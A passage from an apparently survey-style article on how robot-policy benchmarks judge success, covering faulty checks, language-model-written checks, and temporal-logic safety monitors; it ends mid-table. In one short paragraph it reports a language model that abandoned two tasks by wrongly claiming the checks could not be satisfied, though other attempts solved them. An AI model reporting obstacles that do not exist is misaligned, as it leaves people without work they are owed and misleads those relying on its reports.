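Song and colleagues created their 61 situations deliberately, so the count does not measure how often a policy would reach them. To find out, they repaired the checks and scored the same rollouts with the old and new versions. The verdict changed in at most 9.1 per cent of a policy's rollouts, and never for two policies. Success rates fell on RoboTwin 2.0 and RoboCasa365, where missed failures were more common, and rose on RoboDojo, where the checks had been too strict. The policies' ranking stayed the same on all three benchmarks.

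These averages hide large errors on single tasks. In one RoboTwin task, the robot has to press a bell, but the original check counted a press when the gripper had only stopped above it. With the repaired check, the success rate of the policy X-VLA dropped from 95 to 20 per cent, and that of π0.5 fell to zero. A search for failures that relied on the original check would have missed all those runs. Chen and colleagues did find that corrections changed rankings, but they compared versions of one policy on individual tasks, where the gaps were often only a few percentage points.

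Some benchmark faults are outside the check. The audit by Chen and colleagues found 22 bugs and 4 design limitations across the seven benchmarks, including problems with instructions and starting scenes. In some RoboCasa scenes, an object can start on the counter where it should go, so the task is complete before the robot moves. In LIBERO-PRO, a harder variant of LIBERO, the instruction could be to turn on the stove while the check required it to be off. Fixing the bugs raised one policy's success rate on a group of LIBERO-PRO tasks from 0.4 to 53.2 per cent. A search that used the faulty version would have reported failures almost everywhere in that group.

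For a failure search, the share of reported failures that are false alarms matters more than the share of all verdicts that are wrong. According to *When the World Is the Test Suite*, *OpenRUA* analysed 413 failed runs by one strong agent. In 79 of them the cause was a criterion that the instruction did not state, and in 19 the check contradicted the instruction, together 24 per cent of the failures. The figure may be lower for policies that, unlike this agent, were trained on a benchmark's demonstrations and can learn the unstated criteria from them.

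When a policy is very good, most of its reported failures can be false alarms. *Mixture of Horizons in Action Chunking* (2025) reports a manual inspection of failed LIBERO runs. In some, the robot had finished the task but the simulator did not register it, and in others a bug had stuck the bowl to another dish. Without these two faults, the success rate on one group of tasks would have been 99.8 per cent instead of 98.8, so about five in six reported failures in that group came from the benchmark rather than the policy.

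Testers can also blame the check too quickly. *Skeptic* (2026) describes a language model that coordinated attempts to write robot programs for a set of LIBERO-PRO tasks. The model gave up on two tasks, after concluding that no robot could centre the object precisely enough to satisfy the check in one, and that a bottle of ketchup could not come to rest in the required pose in the other. Programs from other attempts solved both tasks in every test run. A tester who suspects a check should recreate the disputed state, run the original code on it and look at the scene, as Song and colleagues did.

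## Success checks written by language models

A search can reuse a hand-written check as long as the instruction stays the same. Zhao and colleagues moved the objects, the camera and the lamp but kept each task's instruction, so they needed only one check per task. A search that generates new instructions needs a new check for each one, and it can generate tasks much faster than a developer can write the checks. Researchers therefore ask a language model to write them. The simulator still supplies the predicates, such as whether one object is inside another, and the model chooses and combines them.

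### From GenSim to current systems

In *GenSim*, Wang, Ling and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 invent tabletop tasks and write the code for each one, including its goal. They tested whether the code had correct syntax, whether it ran in the simulator and whether a scripted demonstration completed the task. They acknowledge that these tests can't detect a mismatch between the instruction and what the task requires. People found this hard to judge too. *When the World Is the Test Suite* reports that three users reviewed 30 of the generated tasks and accepted 80, 63 and 41 per cent.

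*RoboGen* (2023) describes a pipeline that also generates scenes and training rewards. According to the same survey, a manual review of 155 of its tasks found 13 with faulty scenes and 6 with faulty supervision. One reward, meant to teach a robot to fold a chair, encouraged it to unfold the chair.

In *AnyTask* (Gong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), the language model writes the success check first, then uses it to guide the rest of the task's code, such as the reward and the scripted policy. This keeps the parts consistent, but if the model misreads the task when writing the check, the rest of the code will probably repeat the mistake. As a safeguard, a vision-language model also judges the rollouts, and the system monitors how often it agrees with the check.

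*SEES* (2026) describes a system in which a robot practises the steps it fails most often. GPT-5.6-Sol receives the instruction, the names of the relevant objects and the documentation for the simulator's functions, and writes a short Python function that returns true when the step is complete. The generated checks and the benchmark's official checks gave the same final result in 95.9 per cent of 900 rollouts across 18 RoboCasa365 tasks. All the disagreements were in five tasks, where the checks differed on about 15 per cent of rollouts.

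Some newer pipelines divide the work among several agents, so that one agent's misreading is less likely to affect both the task and its check. *When the World Is the Test Suite* gives two examples. In PyRUA-DataFarm, one agent writes the success check, and the pipeline freezes it before another agent writes the robot's program. A reviewer then examines every rendered episode. In Gym-Anything for Robotics, an agent tries to break each generated simulation using only legal robot actions. It found a real defect in about three-quarters of 25 simulations.

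The survey also describes a coding agent that had to build its own success detector. It used 16 episodes to calibrate a check for object placement. The check later classified 699 attempts as successes, and 91 per cent of those classifications were wrong.

### How MANGO builds an ordered check

Valle and colleagues designed MANGO to check each step of a task as well as its result. It starts from a set of instructions, the simulator's functions and a list of the objects in the scene, and works in three stages.

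Each atomic task in the library is a single manipulation, such as opening, picking up or placing, with blanks for the objects. A model might first propose "put" as an atomic task for moving a can of soup into a basket. The reviewing models would split this into pick_up(object) and place(object, target), because the robot can succeed at one and fail at the other. They also merge duplicates such as "pick" and "pick up".

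**A check for each atomic task.** The model writes these checks with the simulator's own functions. One candidate check for picking up tested only the object's height. A reviewing model pointed out that an object can be high enough without being in the gripper. The finished example in the paper requires both conditions:

up(object) ∧ incontact(object, gripper)

**An ordered check for the whole instruction.** MANGO splits the instruction into atomic tasks, fills in the objects and decides which steps must come first. For "store the bottle of water in the fridge", the result is:

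(Open(fridge) ∥ Pick(bottle)) ≺ Place(bottle, fridge) ≺ Close(fridge)

The symbol ∥ means the robot can do the two steps in either order, and ≺ means everything on its left must be complete before the next step. The program checks these conditions during the rollout and reports any step that remains incomplete.

Each stage uses models in three roles. A generator proposes a draft, assessors look for particular kinds of fault, and a judge reads their reports and accepts the draft or returns it with corrections. In the last stage, one assessor checks the order of the steps, another checks whether each condition fits its step, and a third checks whether the named objects exist in the scene. An ordinary program also tries to parse and run the success check. The judge can ask for up to 10 rounds of changes in the first two stages and 25 in the last.

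The last stage took just under six minutes on average, less than the time for two rollouts in the same experiments. A new instruction may need only this stage, because MANGO can reuse the two libraries, and three or four varied instructions were usually enough to produce the same library of atomic tasks as the full set. However, Valle and colleagues tested MANGO on 34 instructions from existing benchmarks and assumed that each stated the goal clearly. A search that invents instructions would probably produce some that are ambiguous or impossible.

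### Code that does not run

A generated check may crash because it calls a function that doesn't exist or passes the wrong kind of argument. For example, to test whether one object is on another, the simulator may need the name of a region on the lower object, but the models often supplied the object itself.

Valle and colleagues ran several versions of the pipeline ten times on each of two benchmarks. LIBERO_10 has 10 multi-step tasks, and RoboCasa Humanoid Tabletop has 24 tasks for a humanoid robot. The single-model versions keep the three stages but have no assessors or judge.

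| Pipeline | Share that ran, LIBERO_10 | Share that ran, RoboCasa Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| MANGO | 0.790 | 0.933 |
| MANGO with open models | 0.513 | 0.446 |
| MANGO without the program that runs each draft | 0.470 | 0.037 |
| Single proprietary model | 0.113 | 0.008 |
| Single open model | 0.000 | 0.000 |

Discussion among models was not enough to produce checks that ran reliably. When the researchers removed only the program that runs each draft, fewer than 4 per cent of the RoboCasa checks ran, even though the assessors and judge still reviewed every check.

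A success check that crashes is easy to notice. Gong and colleagues report that with o1-mini, the code ran for 64 per cent of tasks, and errors in the success check stopped it for another 16 per cent. A pipeline can discard such tasks or try again, but if it discards them, the search will cover fewer of the tasks that are hard to specify. In the MANGO experiments, only one of the ten checks generated for one LIBERO task ran, so that task contributed 10 of the 790 LIBERO runs in the later comparison of verdicts.

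### Code that tests the wrong thing

A change that makes more of the generated checks run can also make the checks worse. When Valle and colleagues removed the library of atomic tasks, the share of LIBERO checks that ran rose from 80 to 99 per cent, but the checks' similarity to handwritten reference checks fell from 0.91 to 0.69, on a scale where 1 means identical text. Most of the new checks left out intermediate steps and tested mainly the final state, which is easier to code.

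MANGO treated the benchmarks' hand-written checks as correct and compared their verdicts with those of the generated checks that ran. On LIBERO, the generated checks raised 8 false alarms and missed no failures in 790 runs. All eight came from checks that tested whether a door was closed but named the wrong object.

The 2,024 runs on RoboCasa produced 158 false alarms and 97 misses. Incorrect arguments, which are coding errors, caused 85 of the false alarms, all on four tasks.

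Nearly half of the misses came from one task, putting an object in a container. In 48 of 98 runs, the hand-written check reported a failure and MANGO's check passed the run. Valle and colleagues explain that the object sometimes bounced out after the robot had placed it, which they blame on the simulator's physics. They consider the placement a success.

They may be right that a real object wouldn't bounce like that. But the same check would presumably also pass a run in which the robot put a cup on the shelf and then knocked it to the floor, because the placing step had already been completed. The hand-written check would correctly fail that run. Valle and colleagues acknowledge that MANGO needs another monitor to test whether a condition stays true. It would also need rules for collisions and contact forces.

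### Correct code on a faulty predicate

The first results were worse, partly because of two faulty simulator functions. In LIBERO, the function for "lifted" compared an object's height with a threshold measured from the ground. In some scenes this threshold was below the table top, so an object resting on the table counted as lifted. In RoboCasa, the function that measured the distance between an object and the robot used the centre of the hand incorrectly. Valle and colleagues corrected both functions and repeated the experiments. The false alarms and misses below are again measured against the hand-written checks.

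| | LIBERO, before | LIBERO, after | RoboCasa, before | RoboCasa, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs | 790 | 790 | 2,077 | 2,024 |
| False alarms | 128 | 8 | 153 | 158 |
| Misses | 8 | 0 | 61 | 97 |
| Same verdict | 83% | 99% | 90% | 87% |
| Correct failed step | 50% | 100% | 35% | 70% |

Before the correction, MANGO's checks rejected every successful run on three of the ten LIBERO tasks. A search would have reported a failure in every scene it tried for those tasks, even with a flawless policy. Reviewing the generated code might not have revealed the problem, because "lifted and in contact with the gripper" is a reasonable definition of picking something up.

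Any check that calls a faulty function can give a wrong result. In a shared library, the same check for picking up may serve almost every task, so one fault can affect them all. A single repair then fixes them all too. The fault may also go unnoticed until someone generates a more detailed check. For example, the hand-written goal for the drawer task depends on where the bowl ends up and never calls the function for "lifted", so it can't reveal a fault in that function.

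The researchers discovered the faulty functions while testing how well MANGO identifies the first step that went wrong (failure localisation). They watched videos of failed runs, noted that step and compared it with MANGO's output. After the correction, MANGO identified the step correctly in all 96 LIBERO runs they inspected and in 70 per cent of 240 RoboCasa runs. Many of the remaining errors involved grasping or releasing, where a simulated object sometimes stuck to the hand.

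Localisation is useful in a failure search because it can distinguish runs in which the robot never grasped the bottle from runs in which it dropped the bottle outside the fridge. A hand-written goal check gives the same result for both. But the accuracy figures cover only runs that both checks marked as failures, and they aren't compared with guessing, which would sometimes be right because most of these tasks have only a few steps.

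### What agreement with a hand-written check can show

After the correction, MANGO identified the right step twice as often on RoboCasa, but agreement with the hand-written checks fell from 90 to 87 per cent. A team that measured only agreement might have concluded that the correction made the checks worse.

When generated checks are scored by how often they agree with hand-written ones, a generated check that avoids a mistake in the hand-written check is marked wrong. In the MANGO experiments, a closing door pushed a misplaced bottle into a cabinet. The hand-written check passed the run, so MANGO's correct report of a failure counted as a false alarm. Valle and colleagues attribute 48 false alarms on three tasks to cases like this, but their results table lists only 25 for those tasks.

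High agreement with a hand-written check is therefore evidence that a generated check can replace it, but it can't show that the generated check is better. This also applies to the 95.9 per cent agreement in *SEES*, which was measured against the official RoboCasa365 checks. Nearly all the defects that Song and colleagues found in those checks cause misses. The generated check could be right in some of the disagreements, and both checks could be wrong in some cases where they agree.

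When the two checks disagree, someone has to look at the run to find out which is right. Valle and colleagues inspected all 263 disagreements by hand. They report no similar inspection of the 884 runs that both checks passed, which would include any failures that both missed.

The audit method of Song and colleagues is a way to look for shared misses without watching hundreds of ordinary runs. Their model separately describes what the instruction requires and what the code accepts, so that its reading of the task does not come from the code. The visual review is still essential, because it rejected about two-thirds of the situations that had produced the predicted verdict.

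Song and colleagues also tested their repaired checks on the situations that had exposed defects and on 1,233 successful expert episodes, which can reveal checks that are too strict. A search's newly invented task has no expert episodes, so a tester would first need a planner or another policy that can complete it. If every attempt fails, the task may be impossible, the solver may be too weak, or the new check may be wrong.

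## Temporal logic rules over the whole motion

MANGO checks that the robot completed each step in order, but not that the result of a step lasts. Temporal logic can express rules about every moment of a run, such as "the cup stays upright throughout" or "the jar stays on the table until its lid is closed". The main argument for this kind of oracle is that a robot can cause harm on the way to the goal and still leave a final scene that looks the same as after a careful run. For example, it can drop a cup and pick it up again, lift an open jar and close it later, or touch a clean plate after handling raw chicken.

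The other argument is consistency. Like a goal check, a formal rule always gives the same verdict on the same recorded states, and the program can also report which rule the robot broke and when. The simulation may be less repeatable. Peng and colleagues started two runs from an identical simulator state with the same random seed. The first camera images differed in 39 per cent of their pixels because of how the simulator renders light, and the two runs had different lengths. When a search replays a failing scene, the robot may therefore move differently.

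*Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) contrasts falsification, which searches for failures, with verification, which tries to prove that a system satisfies its specification. A policy may still be unsafe when falsification finds no failures, so using a formal specification doesn't by itself prove the policy safe.

### The operators

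Linear temporal logic dates from 1977. *LTLf Satisfiability Checking* (Vardi and He, 2014) explains that computer scientists first used it for programs that never stop, so its formulas describe infinite sequences. In 2013, Giuseppe De Giacomo and Moshe Vardi introduced LTLf, which uses the same symbols to describe sequences that end, as a robot's run does.

A formula starts from predicates, each of which is true or false at every time step. It joins them with ¬ (not), ∧ (and), ∨ (or) and → (if, then), and adds operators for time:

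| Formula | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| ○ p | p is true at the next step | |
| □ p | p is true at every step from now to the end | □ Upright(cup) |
| ◇ p | p is true now or at some later step before the run ends | ◇ On(cup, shelf) |
| p U q | q becomes true at some step, and p is true at every step before that | On(jar, table) U Closed(jar) |
| p W q | As above, but q may never become true, in which case p must stay true to the end | On(jar, table) W Closed(jar) |

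People read U as "until" and W as "weak until". An idle robot violates the first jar rule but satisfies the second.

The goal check for the drawer task is a simple temporal formula, ◇(In(bowl, drawer) ∧ Closed(drawer)). Adding □ after ◇ can make such a check stricter. For example, ◇□ On(cup, shelf) requires the cup to reach the shelf and still be there when the run ends, so it would fail a run in which the cup falls off and stays off.

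### A grasp rule, one step at a time

The SafeManip benchmark of Huang and colleagues includes this rule for holding things:

□(Grasped → (Stable U Released))

The rule requires that whenever the robot has grasped an object, the grasp stays stable until the robot releases it. To apply the rule, a program first compiles it into a deterministic finite automaton, a simple machine that is always in one of a fixed number of states. This automaton serves as the monitor. *Mimicking Behaviors in Separated Domains* (2022) explains that every LTLf formula has such an automaton, which accepts exactly the runs that satisfy the formula.

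The monitor for the grasp rule needs three states. It starts in "waiting" and moves to "holding" when a stable grasp begins. A release takes it back to "waiting". If the grasp becomes unstable before the release, it moves to "violated" and stays there. This is what happens in an invented run in which the cup slips:

| Step | What happens | Grasped | Stable | Released | Monitor | Monitor with re-arming |
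|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The gripper approaches the cup | no | no | no | waiting | waiting |
| 2 | The gripper closes on the cup | yes | yes | no | holding | holding |
| 3 | The robot lifts the cup | yes | yes | no | holding | holding |
| 4 | The cup slips in the fingers | yes | no | no | violated | violated |
| 5 | The grip steadies | yes | yes | no | violated | reset |
| 6 | The robot puts the cup on the shelf and lets go | no | no | yes | violated | waiting |

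An end-state check would pass this run. The basic monitor correctly fails it, but its output is the same whether the cup slipped once briefly or five times. Huang and colleagues therefore pair each rule with a recovery condition, which for this rule is that the object is steady again or has left the gripper. The program records the violation, waits for the recovery and then resets ("re-arms") the monitor, so it can count slips separately and measure how long each one lasts.

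### Why the readable rule needs repairs

Huang and colleagues found that the grasp rule gives wrong verdicts on real recordings. If a run ends while the robot is still holding the cup properly, the rule reports a violation because no release has happened. They fixed this false alarm by replacing "until" with a form of "weak until".

The rule can also miss a drop. If the cup slides out of the closing gripper and lands on the table, the simulator signals can look like a release. A second rule now treats a release as deliberate only if the gripper was opening or something was already supporting the object. Contact readings also flicker, so a grasp can seem to vanish for a single frame (a twentieth of a second). The program therefore accepts a change in what the robot is holding only after it has lasted five frames.

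A monitor can't report that a rule with "eventually" has been broken until the last frame, because the rule might still be satisfied. For example, SafeManip's rule for letting go is □(Released → ◇Settled), meaning that every released object must eventually come to rest. The implemented version sets a five-second limit for settling.

After these repairs, the 10 readable templates had become 20 working rules over 52 predicates. Temporal rules that haven't been tested on recordings probably have similar faults.

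The predicates also need thresholds. A grasp counts as stable if the object moves less than 3 centimetres and turns less than 0.3 radians (about 17 degrees) relative to the gripper between consecutive frames. The program takes a new reference position at every frame, so it doesn't add up small movements. A cup that slid through the fingers by 1 centimetre per frame would count as stable, even though it would move 10 centimetres in half a second. If it then fell out, the second rule could still catch the drop.

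### What the rules find

SafeManip's ten templates cover eight categories of hazard:

| Category | What the rules require |
|---|---|
| Collision and contact | The robot avoids unintended contact |
| Grasp stability | A grasp stays stable until the release |
| Release stability | A released object comes to rest |
| Cross-contamination | After touching raw food, the robot touches nothing clean until it has been sanitised |
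| Action onset | The robot starts an action only when it is safe, for example when the burner is free |
| Mechanism | If a moving door or drawer hits something, the robot backs off |
| Containment | Whatever the robot pours or transfers ends up in the intended container |
| Enclosure and access (three templates) | The robot reaches in only when the door is fully open, adds nothing to an occupied microwave, and lets go only once the object is inside |

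Huang and colleagues applied the rules to seven policies on 50 RoboCasa365 tasks and 40 LIBERO tasks, with 50 rollouts per task. Five of the policies ran on RoboCasa365, where between 29 and 42 per cent of each policy's rollouts broke at least one rule. On LIBERO the range was 3 to 27 per cent, but those tasks are shorter and have less to check. Six of the 20 rules never applied there because the scenes have no taps, push buttons or raw food. On RoboCasa365, the share of rollouts with a violation rose from 12 per cent on single-action tasks to 60 per cent on the longest ones.

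Longer tasks also give a robot more chances to break a rule. To allow for this, Huang and colleagues count triggered events, the occasions on which a rule applies. Each grasp triggers the grasp rule, for example, and each release triggers the rule about settling. For each rule they report:

violations per triggered event = number of violations ÷ number of triggered events

A rule that is never triggered adds nothing to either number, so a robot gets no credit for avoiding contamination in a kitchen without raw food. The correction changes which hazards look worst. On RoboCasa365, unintended contact triggered its rule 8 to 19 times per rollout and releases triggered theirs about twice, so the contact rule produced far more violations even though the risk per event was similar. The ranking of the policies did not change.

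Success rate was a poor guide to safety when Huang and colleagues compared three versions of one policy, GR00T N1.5, that differed only in their training data. Success rates ranged from 17.8 to 54.7 per cent, while violations per triggered event stayed between 0.049 and 0.055. The paper also suggests that more capable policies can be less safe on RoboCasa365, but the evidence is a statistically insignificant correlation across five policies. On LIBERO, the more successful policies were clearly safer.

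Huang and colleagues treat some violations of the contamination rule as a property of the benchmark, RoboCasa365. It has no action for sanitising anything, so once the robot has touched raw food, the rule forbids it to touch clean objects for the rest of the run. Many scenes also start with raw food on a board or plate. A policy can therefore break the rule even when it does the task exactly as people demonstrated it. A search for failures should leave this rule out, or it will report failures that the policy had no reasonable way to avoid.

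### How far to trust the monitor

Huang and colleagues checked their monitor on recordings of people successfully steering the robot through the tasks, which a good monitor should rarely flag. On RoboCasa365 it flagged 0.73 per cent of instances (an instance is roughly one rule applied to one run), compared with 6.6 per cent for the policies. On LIBERO it flagged 0.10 per cent for the recordings and 0.8 per cent for the policies.

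A reviewer then examined all 81 violations in the human recordings, along with 19 instances that the monitor had passed, and agreed with the monitor on all 100. This is good evidence that false alarms are rare on human demonstrations, but weaker evidence about policies, because none of the 100 instances came from a policy. A struggling policy grasps repeatedly and bumps into things in ways that a human operator seldom does, and noisy contact readings would cause the most trouble during this behavior. The reviewer also saw the monitor's verdict and a timeline of its predicates next to the video, which may have encouraged agreement.

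The audit provides very little evidence about how often the monitor misses violations. If the monitor had missed a violation in 1 per cent of the instances it passed, a random sample of 19 of those instances would contain no misses about 83 per cent of the time. But the team's threshold experiments covered 6,680 instances, and at that miss rate they would include more than 60 misses, nearly as many as the 81 violations in the audit.

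Those experiments varied seven thresholds one at a time. Six made no difference to any verdict. The seventh sets how long an unintended contact may last before it counts as a violation. Agreement with the reviewer stayed at 100 per cent up to the chosen limit of 20 frames, or one second, and fell to 75 per cent at 40 frames. These results come from human demonstrations, in which few objects are likely to move at borderline speeds, so the other six thresholds could matter more for policies.

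The contact rule seems the most likely to miss failures. It depends only on which things touch and for how long, not on force. An arm that knocks over a wine glass in a tenth of a second doesn't violate the rule because the contact is too short, but an arm that rests gently against the glass for two seconds does. The rule also allows a held object to touch the fixture where it belongs, so a robot can chip a cup on the edge of the shelf without violating it, however hard the blow. Detecting the chip would also require a model of damage.

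### Tasks built around safety rules

SafeManip adds rules to existing tasks, whereas for ManiGuard, Peng and colleagues designed 200 new tasks in which a robot could plausibly reach the goal either safely or unsafely. These tasks fall into six families, each with its own rule. "Intact" means that an object has neither fallen to the floor nor tipped too far. The last column gives the highest share of rollouts, achieved by any fine-tuned policy, that reached the goal without a violation.

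| Family | Safety rule | Best safe completion |
|---|---|---|
| Clutter: take an object from among tableware | □ Intact(everything); in 26 of the 55 tasks, also □ ¬Spilled(liquid) | 81.2% |
| Cabinet: put an object in a drawer | □(Intact(target) ∧ Intact(obstacle)) | 1.9% |
| Lid: cover a container, then move it | (On(container, table) W On(lid, container)) ∧ □ ¬Dropped(container) | 10.0% |
| Stack: take an object from a stack | □(Intact(stack) ∧ Intact(target)) | 20.2% |
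| Jar: close a jar, then move it | (On(jar, table) W Closed(jar)) ∧ □ Intact(jar) | 26.9% |
| Dusty: wipe a container, then add food | □(¬Touched(food) ∧ ¬Dropped(food)) | 1.3% |

All these rules use only "always" and "weak until", so any violation happens at a definite step and nothing later can undo it. The monitor can therefore report each violation immediately, without the time limits that SafeManip needs. It doesn't stop the run, so the robot can still finish the task.

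Before each run, the program also checks that the starting scene doesn't break a rule. Any violation before the robot first touches a relevant object doesn't count against the policy.

Each task has five versions with the same safety rule: the original and four that change the target's colour, the wording of the instruction, the position of the objects or the room. Between 6 and 21 per cent of the fine-tuned policies' successful rollouts were unsafe, and an oracle that checked only the goal would have passed them. The policies π0 and π0.5 had almost equal success rates on the original tasks, at 32.0 and 31.8 per cent, but π0 broke a rule in 23.8 per cent of rollouts and π0.5 in 17.5 per cent.

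Correcting for robots that never engage makes a large difference for π0.5. Before fine-tuning, π0.5 engaged in 41 per cent of rollouts and broke a rule in 54 per cent of those. Afterwards it engaged in 84 per cent and broke a rule in only 21 per cent of those. The violation rate across all rollouts shows little of this improvement, falling only from 22.3 to 17.5 per cent. SafeManip's triggered events make the same correction more finely, because a robot that touches a jar and then freezes has not triggered the grasp rule.

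The monitor records when a policy breaks a rule, which a single verdict can't show. The weakest policies usually broke a rule almost as soon as they touched something. In the stack family, half of π0.5's violations came more than a quarter of the way from first contact to the end of the run, when it was already handling the objects.

### The comparison with a physical robot

Peng and colleagues also ran three fine-tuned policies on a physical Franka arm, in scenes that approximately matched one clutter task and one shortened cabinet task. They compared 12 combinations of policy, task and condition, with 30 simulated and 30 physical rollouts for each. Success rates in simulation correlated closely with those on the physical arm (0.91), but violation rates barely correlated (0.09).

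The total counts across the three policies show where the two differ. In the changed scenes, the target looked different or the objects had moved.

| Rollouts with a violation | Simulated | Physical |
|---|---|---|
| Clutter, original scene | 0 of 90 | 4 of 90 |
| Clutter, changed scene | 0 of 90 | 53 of 90 |
| Cabinet, original scene | 27 of 90 | 29 of 90 |
| Cabinet, changed scene | 19 of 90 | 37 of 90 |

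In the original cabinet scene, the total numbers of violations in simulation and on the real arm look similar only because the differences for individual policies cancel out. GR00T N1.6, for instance, had 12 violations in simulation and 21 on the real arm.

It is unclear how much of this is due to the oracle. The monitor needs simulator state, so a human operator scored the physical runs. The operator may have been stricter than the monitor, which allows ordinary objects in the clutter family to tilt by up to 45 degrees and counts them as dropped only when they are close to the floor. The simulated physics may also produce too few violations, and the simulated and physical scenes were not identical. The monitor found no violation in any of the 5,775 clutter rollouts of the main simulated study, so a search that relied on it would have reported the clutter tasks as perfectly safe, although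 the physical results suggest that they are not.

### Rules without simulator state

These rules depend on privileged state, which matters little for a search in simulation. On a real robot, however, the predicates have to come from sensors, and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they have not measured how the resulting errors would affect their monitor.

*Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (Kapoor, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) keeps the temporal operators but defines the predicates with reference images. An engineer supplies images of a condition, such as "the object is not in the gripper". A pretrained vision network converts each image into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that similar scenes get similar numbers. The predicate is true when the embedding of the current camera image is close enough to that of a reference image.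 In the paper's example, the maximum distance is 0.409, and four frames have distances of 0.327, 0.374, 0.403 and 0.427. The rule □ NotGrasped therefore fails at the fourth frame, when the gripper has taken hold of the object.

They tested the method on five recordings of real robots and scored it with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls with both missed and falsely reported events. The monitor averaged 0.813 at recognising the phases of a task and got their order right in four of the five recordings. The vision-language model Qwen2-VL averaged 0.390, but it has only 2 billion parameters and dates from 2024, so the comparison is weak evidence about current video judges. The test also measured recognition of normal phases, which may be easier than recognising a spill. On a simulated block-sorting task, where the ground truth came from the simulator, the score was only 0.593.

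A more lenient limit misses fewer real events but produces more false detections. In a simulated navigation task, loosening the limit raised the share of real events that the monitor detected from 83 to 93 per cent, but lowered the share of its detections that were correct from 87 to 79 per cent. The temporal formula is still exact with predicates like these, but its verdict is only as reliable as the image comparison.

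### Who writes the rules and labels the objects

Reusing rules across tasks reduces the work of writing them. SafeManip's 20 rules apply to all 90 tasks, whereas a goal check applies to only one. The rules refer to "the grasped object" or "the target fixture", and a program fills in the names, mostly from the task's existing success condition. A new simulator needs new code for the predicates but no new rules. A search that invents instructions could therefore reuse the whole set, as long as each new task comes with a success condition.

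The same generality limits what the rules can detect. They describe hazards common to many tasks, so a robot that carefully delivers the wrong cup breaks none of the rules. Someone still has to specify the task, with either a goal check or a task-specific temporal rule.

Language models may also help with this. *Video2STL* (2026) describes a system in which a vision-language model watches one human demonstration and drafts rules in signal temporal logic. This related language handles measured quantities such as distance and can also express how narrowly a run satisfies a rule. The system uses the same prompts for every manipulation task, including an instruction not to treat the human's exact timing as a requirement. However, one demonstration is weak evidence for a rule, because it can show that a person closed the jar before lifting it but not whether the order mattered.

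Many rules also depend on facts about objects that the physics engine doesn't supply, such as which foods are raw and which dishes are fragile. Huang and colleagues built a database of 262 kinds of object and fixture, with 60 properties and 1,569 links between them. Some links come from the simulator's data, others follow from simple rules such as "uncooked meat is raw", and a language model helped propose the rest, which the team then checked. This work is manageable for one benchmark, but a search that adds new objects has to extend the database. If a label is missing, the rules that depend on it don't apply, and the monitor reports no problem.

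A correct label is useful only if a rule refers to it. In SafeManip's working rules, "fragile" matters only when the robot places an object or empties a container. At that moment, no more than two other objects may be within a centimetre of the fragile one. The contact rule does not use the label, so the robot may bump a crystal glass for as long as a saucepan.

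## Signal temporal logic robustness as a margin of safety

The monitors of Huang and colleagues reduce every measurement to true or false before applying a rule, so an object that slips in the gripper by just under the limit gets the same result as one that doesn't move at all. Signal temporal logic (STL) instead uses the measurements to compute a number for each rollout, called its robustness, which is positive if the rollout satisfies the rule and negative if it breaks the rule. If the robustness is close to zero, a small change in the measurements could have reversed the verdict.

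STL robustness scores help identify near misses. A true-or-false monitor passes both a robot that keeps a cup level and one that tilts it almost to the limit, but their robustness scores differ. *SPECOLA* (2026) describes a tool that automatically builds STL monitors for simulated robots and reports these scores to complement the success rate.

### Formulas and their scores

STL dates from a 2004 paper by Maler and Nickovic, according to Manganaris and colleagues. It uses the operators of linear temporal logic with two changes. Every predicate compares a measured quantity with a threshold, which one can always write as f(x) ≥ 0, where x is the state of the robot and the scene. Each temporal operator can also have a time window, so ◇[0,26] means "at some point in the next 26 seconds". The grammar is short:

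φ ::= f(x) ≥ 0 | ¬φ | φ₁ ∧ φ₂ | φ₁ U[a,b] φ₂

A formula φ takes any of the four forms between the bars. "Or", "if, then", "always" and "eventually" are abbreviations for combinations of these. The robustness of a formula, written ρ, follows from the robustness of its parts:

| Formula | Robustness at time t |
|---|---|
| f(x) ≥ 0 | f(x) at time t |
| ¬φ | −ρ(φ) |
| φ₁ ∧ φ₂ | the smaller of ρ(φ₁) and ρ(φ₂) |
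| φ₁ ∨ φ₂ | the larger of ρ(φ₁) and ρ(φ₂) |
| φ₁ → φ₂ | the larger of −ρ(φ₁) and ρ(φ₂) |
| □[a,b] φ | the minimum of ρ(φ) between t + a and t + b |
| ◇[a,b] φ | the maximum of ρ(φ) between t + a and t + b |
| φ₁ U[a,b] φ₂ | the maximum, over times t′ in the window, of the smaller of ρ(φ₂) at t′ and the minimum of ρ(φ₁) before t′ |

The robustness of an "and" formula is the minimum of its parts' robustness values, because violating either part violates the whole formula. "Always" takes the minimum over time for the same reason. "Eventually" takes the maximum over time, because the requirement only has to hold at one moment.

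*Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications for Continuous-Time Signals* (Fainekos and Pappas, 2009) developed this scoring for metric temporal logic, a close relative of STL. *Robust Satisfaction of Temporal Logic over Real-Valued Signals* (Donzé and Maler, 2010) restated it for STL and added a way to measure margins in time.

### What the score guarantees

A positive score means the run satisfies the formula, and a negative score means the run violates it. Fainekos and Pappas leave a score of exactly zero undecided, because a value on the boundary may be allowed or forbidden. Donzé and Maler count zero as satisfying the formula.

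The size of the score is also a margin of safety, because the verdict stays the same if every measurement changes by less than that amount. For example, a run that scores 3 on "the tilt never exceeds 30 degrees" would get the same verdict if the tilt had been almost 3 degrees greater at every moment.

The score can understate the true margin when a formula contains "or" or "eventually". Fainekos and Pappas give the example of a signal that stays at 0 and must always be either between −1 and 2 or between −2 and 1. Together the ranges cover everything from −2 to 2, so the true margin is 2. But the signal is 1 away from the nearer edge of each range, so the score is 1. The score is exact when a run satisfies a rule built only from "and" and "always", as many safety rules are, and each predicate measures the true distance to its limit.

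All of this applies only to the recorded motion. With a tilt margin of 3 degrees, the robot could still fail if the cup started a centimetre further left, because a learned policy might then take a very different path. Fainekos and Pappas can extend a score to nearby starting conditions only if the system's runs from those conditions are known to stay close together, which would be hard to establish for a VLA. A small margin is therefore a good reason to test similar scenes, though those scenes could be unsafe even when the margin is large.

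### Scoring the cup of water

Suppose the cup must stay under 30 degrees of tilt throughout and must come within 0.05 metres of its place on the shelf:

□(tilt < 30) ∧ ◇(distance < 0.05)

Here are four moments from an invented run:

| Time | Tilt (degrees) | 30 − tilt | Distance (metres) | 0.05 − distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 0 | 30 | 0.60 | −0.55 |
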